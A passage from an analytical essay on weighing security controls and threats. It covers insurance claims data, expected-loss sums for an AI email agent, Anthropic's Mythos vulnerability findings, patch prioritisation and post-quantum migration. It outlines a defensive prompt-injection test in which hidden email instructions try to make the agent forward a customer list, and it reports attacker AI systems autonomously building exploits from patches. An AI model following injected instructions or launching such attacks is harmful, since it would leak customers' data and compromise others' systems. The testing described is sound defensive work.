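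Recent claims data supports this. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report*, from an insurer with more than 100,000 policy years of claims data, found that 87% of ransomware claims began with an attacker getting in through a remote access service. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* covers another insurer, Coalition. It reports that 59% of Coalition's ransomware claims where investigators confirmed the targeted technology involved a virtual private network (VPN). Companies buy VPNs as a security control, to give staff a protected connection from outside, but a badly maintained one can raise the expected loss it was meant to reduce.

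One in three of At-Bay's ransomware claims started with SonicWall equipment. If a third of At-Bay's customers used SonicWall, that share would not suggest that they faced a higher risk than other customers. A security leader should look for the claim rate among a product's users as well as the product's share of claims.

At-Bay also looked at victims of the ransomware group Akira, 60% of which had a leading brand of software for detecting attacks on laptops and servers. The only victims that avoided full encryption also had people watching the software's alerts around the clock. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* adds that two-thirds of the Akira attacks came at night or at weekends. This is good evidence that detection software needs people to respond to its alerts. It doesn't give a percentage for the formula, because the figures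 don't show how many companies with round-the-clock monitoring were encrypted anyway, or how many stopped the attack so early that they never made a claim. Buyers should also check whether an insurer sells the service it recommends.

Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) concludes that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, since a business is now twice as likely to have an incident as it was five years ago. That doesn't follow, because if attackers have become much more active, companies might have suffered even more incidents without the extra spending.

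Almost none of this evidence covers controls made for AI. No study in the review measured whether companies with guardrails lose less money than those without, and the published parts of the 2026 claims reports don't either. Woods and Seymour say that none of the controls they reviewed would stop a deepfake of a company's leaders, because the attacker doesn't need to break into the network. The call-back check described earlier would help, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on claims.

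The evidence applies indirectly to some AI risks. A Langflow server on the public internet is part of a company's attack surface, and removing an email agent's permissions is much like restricting an administrator's account. The studies support reducing exposure and permissions far more strongly than they support any filter, although nobody has tested these measures on agents.

### Three objections

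Frequency estimates for AI agents are guesses, but the decision may not depend on them. Suppose one colleague thinks thieves will succeed once every 50 years and another thinks once every two years. The Open Group suggests running the analysis both ways. The expected annual loss is then either $40,000 or $1 million. The permission change is worth making in both cases, with a net value of $12,000 or $780,000. Adding the guardrail afterwards loses money in both cases, since it would cost $150,000 and prevent only $2,400 or $60,000 of loss.

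Their disagreement would matter if the company refused to change the agent's permissions, because the guardrail alone would then lose $138,000 a year or gain $150,000, depending on which of them is right. In that case, the company may do better to wait, run a small trial or collect evidence before it decides. The next section covers these options.

**Rare, very large losses can make up most of the expected loss.** Suppose 95 of every 100 thefts through the agent cost $1 million and the other five cost $21 million. The average is still $2 million, but the five big thefts account for more than half of it. A company that estimated the average from five past thefts would have a 77% chance of having seen no big one, and would then estimate $1 million, half the true figure.

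An average also doesn't show whether the company would survive a large loss. If the company expects one theft in ten years, the chance of a $21 million theft is one in 200 each year, or about 5% over a decade. A company with $15 million in reserves should worry about such a theft more than the $200,000 average suggests. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason. The Open Group distinguishes a company's capacity for loss, which is how much it could lose and stay solvent, from the loss its managers are willing to tolerate. The security leader should report the chance of exceeding each.

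This objection changes which controls look good. Suppose the engineers let the agent read only the last 30 days of email, and this turns every $21 million theft into a $1 million one. The limit wouldn't prevent any thefts, but it would halve the expected loss and remove the threat to the company's survival. Woods and Böhme reviewed the published studies and concluded that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional, so there is no reason to think the methods companies use for fires and lawsuits can't work here. Their review predates agents that can act by themselves.

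**Precise numbers can be security theatre too.** An expected loss of $197,342 would reassure a board more than "somewhere between $40,000 and $1 million", but it would be less justified. The Open Group's rule is that a result can't be more precise than the least precise number used to calculate it. Estimates of "once in ten years" and "$2 million" barely justify an expected loss of "$200,000" a year.

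The usual alternative, a chart of high, medium and low risks, has the same problem, though it's harder to see. People disagree about what "high" means, and multiplying a likelihood score of 4 by an impact score of 5 gives a meaningless number, because a 4 isn't twice as likely as a 2.

The more serious danger is that somebody chooses the inputs to get the answer they want. If the security leader changes "once in ten years" to "once in three", the guardrail goes from a net loss of $90,000 a year to a net gain of $50,000, and nobody on the board could say that three was wrong. The security leader can guard against this by writing down the estimates and the reasons for them before asking for prices, and by having someone from finance keep the list. The Open Group asks for the same documentation so that other people can challenge the result.

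It also has two warning labels for risks that look small. A risk is "fragile" if a single control keeps it low, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people are attacking. The risks of many AI systems that have had no incidents are probably unstable, and a low risk estimate won't show this unless someone adds the label.

### Testing a control the company already has

A company can replace some guesses with measurements by attacking its own systems. For the email agent, a tester puts a fake customer list in a mailbox the agent can read, then emails the agent from outside with hidden instructions to forward the list. If the list arrives at the tester's outside address, the controls have failed. The tester then tries other wordings and other ways to get the list out. If a mistake could affect real customers, the tests should run on a copy of the system.

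A tester can get the percentage for the formula by running the same attacks with the guardrail on and off. Suppose 20 of 50 attacks work without the guardrail and 14 work with it. That is a 30% reduction, but a difference of six attacks could easily be due to chance, and the tester would need a few hundred attempts to be reasonably sure. If none of 50 attacks works after the permission change, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. The tester should also adapt the attacks to each control, as the section on guardrails explains.

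The useful results are what the tester managed to steal and how long it took anyone to react. Alert counts are a poor substitute. If a guardrail blocks 4,000 prompts in a month, all of them may have been harmless, and the count would rise if the filter got worse at recognising harmless text. In a blog post for ISACA, the security specialist Ali Nouman complains that dashboards count closed vulnerabilities, written policies and deployed controls, and stay green while the company's exposure grows. The metrics he proposes instead, such as the share of AI use that the company can see, are better but still don't measure loss.

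The test should also show what would change if the company removed the control. In the example, turning off the guardrail after the permission change would make little difference, because the agent can't send the list to a stranger anyway. But the result can depend on which control the company removes first. With the guardrail on, removing the permission limit might also seem to make little difference if the tester is unskilled. A company that acted on both results could remove both controls, so it should remove one at a time and test again after each.

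The email agent's risk now depends on one setting that anyone with the right access could reverse, so the guardrail would serve as a backup. But if there were a 5% chance each year that somebody reversed the setting and nobody noticed for the whole year, this would add only about $2,400 a year to the guardrail's value. A small program could try to email an outside address from the agent's account every morning and alert someone if the message got through. It would cost far less than the guardrail and catch the mistake within a day.

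A few controls work mainly by deterring attackers. A planted attack can't measure this effect, because the tester attacks regardless of the control. The company can at least check that attackers would know the control exists, since a filter they don't know about can't deter them.

### Why companies seldom retire controls

In *Security theater is expensive* (2026), Joshua Scott, who leads a security team, lists rituals he has run or seen. In one, managers receive a giant spreadsheet of their staff's access rights every quarter, glance at it and sign. In another, programmers tick a box if a code change affects security, although they often can't tell whether it does. He thinks most of these started as reasonable controls and lost their effect over time, but the routine continued.

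Scott blames compliance most of all, because salespeople need a clean audit report to show customers. Rituals are also easy to count and report, unlike the flaws prevented by an early conversation with a designer. And a control that nobody can defend can survive because "this is how it's always been done."

Fear of blame adds to this. The security leader in the earlier example bought the well-known filter to protect their career, and removing it would be even riskier for them. If a breach followed, their signed and dated decision would make them easy to blame, while the yearly saving would go back into the general budget and earn them no credit.

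Scott sorts all security theatre into three groups. The team removes controls that reduce no risk and that no rule requires, shrinks those that do some good but take too much effort, and automates those that an auditor demands but that need no human judgement. He is willing to keep fully automated theatre for as long as the requirement lasts, because it no longer takes his team's time.

Even an automated report can do harm, because a board or a customer may believe it shows they are protected and take more risk. If a company has to keep such a control, its own risk list should record that the control prevents no loss, so that nobody lowers the expected loss because of it.

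Scott also wants to replace yearly rituals with checks that run continuously, using AI to make them affordable. He admits that his team is only getting started and hasn't shipped any of this. A continuous check can still fail to prevent any losses, so it needs to be tested with the same planted attack as the yearly one.

A control is easier to retire if the company has to decide again whether to keep it. When a company buys a control, it can set an end date, name the test that would justify renewal, and ask someone other than the original buyer to run that test. The email agent's guardrail would come up for renewal with a measured saving of about $12,000 a year and a price of $150,000. The vendor could then cut the price, the company could cancel, or someone would have to justify the $138,000 difference in writing.

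## How should a company respond to a new threat before its size is known?

The company could judge the email agent's guardrail because it had tested the product and knew the price. A security leader facing a new threat has much less information, and the board may want an answer within days. Many security leaders were in this position after an Anthropic announcement on 7 April 2026.

### Mythos and Glasswing

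Anthropic had built a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at attacking software. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gave technical details of some that the developers had already fixed. Willison quoted a passage describing a case in which the model chained four vulnerabilities together to attack a web browser.

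Anthropic was less worried about the flaws than about what Mythos Preview could do with them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could write exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) and combine them into complete break-ins. Attackers never use most known flaws, partly because writing exploits takes skill and time. Earlier models rarely succeeded at it, but Mythos Preview needed no human help after the first prompt, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026).

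Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic argued that others would soon have similar tools, including some who would not use them safely.

Others then repeated the warning. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a joint statement on the threat from advanced AI by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which said, "The timeline is not years, it is months". In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar message, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several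 signatories sell AI or security services, so they gain if companies hurry, but the intelligence agencies have no product to sell.

Sceptics answered that outsiders couldn't check most of the thousands of flaws. The best early test came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Anthropic's model, Mythos, had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in it. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined them, and his team judged only one valid. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, adds that experts have audited curl far more heavily than most software, so new flaws are hard to find there. Stenberg also said that earlier AI tools had led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl.

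### What the counts showed by July

In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), Patrick Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a Berkeley research group's list of AI-assisted discoveries, for a total of 1,061 vulnerabilities. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data on the vulnerabilities that attackers use, and its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities listed 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% he gives for software in general.

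The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 1.4% divides every flaw newly found to be exploited in the half-year, including old ones, by the number of flaws published in that time. A fairer comparison would follow only recently published flaws, and their rate might be lower. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be about 0.7% to 2.2%. So the data rule out attackers exploiting most of the flaws AI finds, but can't show whether AI-found flaws are somewhat more dangerous than others.

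Glasswing's own numbers seem more damning. Anthropic said in May that Claude had made 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs to them, one of which attackers had used. Anthropic's public disclosure ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own publication deadline. Garrity concluded that AI's abilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but that the risk wasn't imaginary.

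He is right that Anthropic should have kept its ledger up to date. But one exploited flaw out of 126 is weak evidence against the April claims, because Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers found them. The number would be low whether Glasswing had fully succeeded or the claims had been entirely exaggerated. Outsiders could test the claims better by examining a random sample of the 23,019 findings and counting how many were real and serious. Nobody seems to have done this.

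Evidence that AI finds many real flaws came from the companies that had to fix them. The Next Web reports that Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, a surge Microsoft attributed to AI. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier. The Next Web added that the feared wave of attacks had not happened.

### Overhyped and getting worse

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. Google had seen attackers use only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. It had also recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

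Those last two figures cover different lengths of time, so the rise is larger than it looks. The monthly number rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. A subheading in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the rise at "almost 100%", which the article's own figures don't support. The number that Google rates high-risk grew faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, according to Help Net Security.

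The danger can grow even as attackers use a smaller share of disclosed flaws. Suppose developers disclosed 100 flaws last year in the software a company runs, and attackers used two. This year developers disclose 300 and attackers use three. The share has halved, from 2% to 1%, but the company has three emergencies to deal with instead of two. It also has 300 updates to sort through instead of 100, so it may take longer to find the three urgent ones.

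Sources disagree about how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year. More recently, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication, which probably explains much of the gap. A company deciding how quickly to update an internet-facing system should plan for attacks within a week of disclosure.

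VulnCheck also counts a wider range of exploited vulnerabilities than Google. It listed 495 in six months. A third were in content management systems, the software that runs websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. The total is therefore more relevant to a retailer with 40 WordPress add-ons than to a bank with none.

### What disclosure delays hide

A flaw usually gets a number in the public catalogue only after the person who found it has told the software's maker and given it time to write a fix. Thousands of Glasswing findings may still be going through this process. Nobody can match an attack to a flaw that isn't in the catalogue, so Garrity's 1.3% doesn't include unpublished flaws.

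Evidence of attacks also arrives late. Investigators may not learn which flaw an intruder used until months after the break-in, so the count for any recent period keeps growing, as Garrity points out. Google thinks public data greatly undercount the flaws AI finds, because cloud companies often fix these flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, and CVE records have no standard tag for them.

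Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that zero-day attacks have risen only slightly either because AI isn't yet good at finding important new flaws, or because spies and brokers are finding plenty and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws. But exploited zero-days jumped to 22 in August, against a monthly average of 11 for the year so far, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). One month is weak evidence, and Google warns that monthly counts vary with software makers' release schedules and attackers' campaigns.

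So it was fair to say "it has not happened" in July, but that was a poor guide to the rest of the year. Google thinks most of the increase in exploited flaws between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026 came from n-days, flaws that the maker has already fixed but that remain open on machines without the update. Based on Google's averages, attackers used about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026.

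A security fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. In November, Google's researchers found an attacker's server left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, an AI system on it compared website software before and after each security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an attack, and launched it at sites still running the old version, without needing anyone's approval. The operator was especially interested in French media and education sites.

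This complicates the case for Glasswing. When defenders find and fix a flaw, the update protects companies that install it but also shows attackers how to attack companies that don't. For example, an AI research agent working for defenders discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and six groups were using it within seven days.

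### Which updates come first

Few companies can install updates that fast. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, companies had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median fix took 43 days. Most of the data predates Mythos.

With more than 10,000 new vulnerabilities a month, telling staff to patch everything faster won't work. Companies have commonly ranked updates by a severity score, which estimates how bad a flaw could be in general. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to US federal civilian agencies, ranks them by risk instead. Garrity lists four things that raise the priority of a flaw:

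- Attackers are known to be using it.
- They can automate the attack, so one person can hit thousands of targets.
- It gives them a lot of control over the machine.
- The machine is exposed to the internet.

In the most urgent cases the deadline can be as short as three days. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, but its ranking is useful to them too. Suppose a company has a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in office printer software that outsiders can't reach. It also has a flaw scored 7.5 in the gateway staff use to log in from home, and attackers are already using that flaw. The old ranking would put the printer first. Under the directive's criteria, the company would fix the gateway within three days and the printer in the normal monthly round.

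AI affects the second criterion most. An agent may now be able to repeat an attack that once needed a skilled person to adapt it to each victim, so a company should not rely on last year's judgement that a flaw was too hard to automate.

Known attacks are a weak criterion when the evidence comes late. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and attackers used 61 of the newly exploited flaws against them. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. For a system on the internet, a company should therefore act on exposure and likely damage without waiting for an official listing.

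Fast updates also can't stop attacks that begin before there is a fix. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 23% of exploited flaws showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. Taking a system off the public internet helps against these attacks, and so does looking for an intruder who may already be inside. When attackers were using a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler equipment in September, Charles Carmakal of Google's Mandiant told customers to check for a break-in before installing the fix, because the update might not remove the attacker.

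A company has reason to be careful about buying another security product in response to an alarm, because attackers exploit those products too. Garrity found that attackers moved faster against security tools, including Microsoft Defender and Splunk, than against most other kinds of software. In Google's data, 14% of the exploited flaws were in security appliances and devices at the edge of the network. A new appliance may still be worth having, but the company will have to update it within three days too.

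### A staged response

A security leader briefing a board about Mythos could have started by separating what Anthropic and others had shown from what they had inferred. The table does this with the evidence available by December.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI can find many real flaws | Shown. Microsoft and others have fixed large numbers and credited AI. |
| Mythos can build complete attacks | Shown in Anthropic's own examples. Outsiders got details only of flaws that developers had fixed. |
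| Criminals will soon have similar tools | Inferred in April. The FBI and Google have since reported automated attacks, mostly on known flaws. |
| This company will suffer more break-ins | Inferred. It depends on what the company exposes and how fast it updates. |

The board is really asking about the last row, and no announcement from an AI company can settle that question. But the company can act without an answer, because some measures are worthwhile whichever forecast turns out to be right.

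In an invented example, a company expects a break-in through an out-of-date system on the internet once every 20 years, at a cost of $3 million, or an expected loss of $150,000 a year. Updating those systems within three days instead of 43 would prevent half the loss and cost $50,000 a year in on-call staff and occasional outages. A vendor also offers an AI system that defends the network by itself, which would prevent half of the remaining loss for $300,000 a year on a three-year contract.

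| Break-ins compared with today | Expected annual loss | Net yearly value of faster updates | Net yearly value of then adding the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $150,000 | +$25,000 | −$262,500 |
| Twice as many | $300,000 | +$100,000 | −$225,000 |
| Ten times as many | $1,500,000 | +$700,000 | +$75,000 |

Faster updates pay for themselves in every row, so the company can start them the same week, even if the security leader and the board disagree completely about Mythos. The AI system pays for itself only if break-ins become more than eight times as common.

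For the AI system, the company should compare the cost of waiting with the cost of being locked into a mistake. Suppose it can't tell whether the right figure is "twice" or "ten times", and six more months of evidence would settle it. If the company waits and the figure is ten times, it misses six months of benefit, or $37,500. If it signs now and the figure is twice, it loses $225,000 a year for three years, or $675,000. Signing now makes sense only if the company is about 95% sure of the worse forecast. If it could cancel the contract after six months, the possible loss would fall to $112,500 and it would need to be only 75% sure. A right to cancel is therefore worth negotiating for, perhaps harder than a discount.

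The sum would come out differently if a single break-in could bankrupt the company, because the average then hides what matters most. It also assumes that somebody will look at the evidence in six months' time. People who have spent half a year arguing against a purchase tend to find that the evidence supports them, and the same goes for people who argued for it. So the company should write down in advance what would change its mind:

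| Evidence | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| For two quarters running, attackers use twice as many flaws in software the company runs as a year earlier | Extend the three-day deadline to important internal systems |
| Twice in a quarter, attackers start using a flaw in an exposed system before the company has updated it | Install those updates automatically, or take the system off the internet |
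| In a trial, the AI system stops a planted attack that existing tools missed | Reopen talks with the vendor |
| None of these happens for a year | Review whether the on-call rota is still worth $50,000 |

The thresholds use quarterly counts because monthly counts are so noisy. They cover the company's own software because a worldwide total would have risen with every WordPress add-on, even if the company had no website.

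The Five Eyes statement also says that it "is not enough to have controls", because leaders need to know that the controls will work in a real incident. A company can test this with little effort. It can choose a harmless update on a Friday afternoon, treat it as the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, and time how long it takes to reach every exposed machine. If that takes 11 days, the company cannot yet meet its three-day deadline.

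### Weaknesses in unnamed ciphers

Companies had even less information about the next alarm. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and said they wouldn't publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST chose these newer ciphers because they should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption.

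The discovery has support from outside the two companies. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, calls it new and valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use. He learned of it from the US through classified channels. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the weakness.

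Some coverage presented the US National Security Agency's warning of 2 December as a response to research Anthropic had published on 30 November. Whitehouse said the two matters were "not in the same ballpark", and the joint statement calls them unrelated. The Anthropic research described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, said that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. A company that believed the coverage might stop moving to the new ciphers because they seemed unsafe, and stay on the older ones, which have the confirmed weakness. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports a similar point from the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio, that older methods such as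 RSA need far fewer quantum resources to break.

The people who know the details have responded at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their move to the new ciphers from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is better evidence than their words, because the move will take a lot of engineering time. The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate". The NCSC has kept its timetable, under which organisations finish their highest-priority moves by the end of 2030 and everything by 2035, and advises most users to take a "measured approach" (NCSC). These positions are compatible if exploiting the weakness would take a government's resources, since governments spend money on attacking targets like AI laboratories and military networks. That explanation is a guess, though it fits what Whitehouse said about criminals.

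### Mosca's rule

In the Mythos example, the company could wait for more information and lose only a few months' benefit. With encryption, delay can do damage that no later spending will repair. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it, and changing the cipher later won't protect the copy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA says that attackers are already collecting traffic this way, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

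Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the company needs to move to a new cipher, and *z* the number of years until attackers can break the old one. The company should already be moving if

*x* + *y* > *z*

The company will keep sending data under the old cipher until it finishes switching to a new one in year *y*. The last of that data has to stay secret for another *x* years, until year *x* + *y*. If the cipher fails before then, somebody can read data that still needs to be secret.

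Suppose a company needs four years to move all its systems. The years in the table are invented.

| Data | Years it must stay secret (*x*) | *x* + *y* | If the cipher fails in 6 years | If it fails in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly results before publication | 0.25 | 4.25 | Safe | Safe |
| Supplier contracts | 5 | 9 | Exposed | Safe |
| Patients' records | 30 | 34 | Exposed | Exposed |

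If the cipher fails in six years, a contract sent today is safe, because it stops mattering in year five. One sent in year three matters until year eight, so an attacker who recorded it has two years to profit from reading it. To protect all its contracts, the company would have to finish moving the contracts system within one year, which is *z* − *x*. For patients' records, even an instant move would be too late to protect what attackers have already recorded, but moving the records system in one year instead of four would keep three years of new records out of their hands.

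Nobody outside a small circle can estimate *z* for the weaknesses announced in December, but the rule still helps. The unpublished results are safe under both forecasts and the patients' records are exposed under both, so the company should move the system that carries the records first and the one that carries the results last. Only the decision about contracts depends on which forecast is right. A company that only ordinary criminals would target can also assume a larger *z* than one that a foreign government might target.

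The rule treats *z* as a date when it is really a range of guesses, and it ignores the value of the exposed data. Data that must stay secret for 30 years doesn't justify an expensive project if its exposure would harm nobody.

It also covers only secrecy, but companies use cryptography to check signatures too, such as when a machine confirms that an update comes from its maker. An attacker can't harvest signatures in advance, but a device's method of checking them may be built into its hardware. If a hospital buys a scanner that will run for 15 years and can't change how it checks updates, the scanner is a problem whenever *z* is below 15. This is why the NSA's list of actions, in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, stresses purchasing terms. Adding a requirement to this year's contract costs far less than buying new hardware in 2033.

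### What to do this month

Several steps make sense whichever algorithms turn out to be weak. The company can list where it uses encryption, which algorithms each system relies on, and who can change them. It can ask its cloud providers when they will finish moving to post-quantum encryption, and it can add post-quantum support to its purchasing terms. It should also let browsers, phones and servers update themselves. Whitehouse says about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything else.

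The list can also help a company replace one cipher with another quickly. Experts recommend this "cryptographic agility" because the new standards may also turn out to have weaknesses. Anthropic said after its November research that it was somewhat less confident in the new standards' mathematics over the long run. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrid schemes, which combine several systems. To defeat a well-designed hybrid of an old cipher and a new one, an attacker has to break both.

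Hurrying to replace every cipher would be a mistake for most companies. Lyubashevsky warns that premature changes could do more harm than good. For example, a rushed change to a payment system can stop payments. An expensive box sold as "AI-proof encryption" deserves even more suspicion. The seller doesn't know which algorithms are weak unless it has been told secrets it can't discuss, so it makes sense to check whether the product uses NIST's published standards. If it does, the company may be able to get the same protection from a free update.

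The company can decide now which events would change its plan. It would move a system at once if its government or the supplier named a cipher the system uses, and it would redo the table if the NCSC brought forward its dates or researchers published a working attack. It can also replace one of the guesses with a measurement by moving one small system to the new ciphers and timing the work. If a job that the IT department expected to take two weeks takes two months, the four-year estimate for *y* is probably too low. With a *y* of ten years, even the quarterly results would be exposed if the cipher failed in six.
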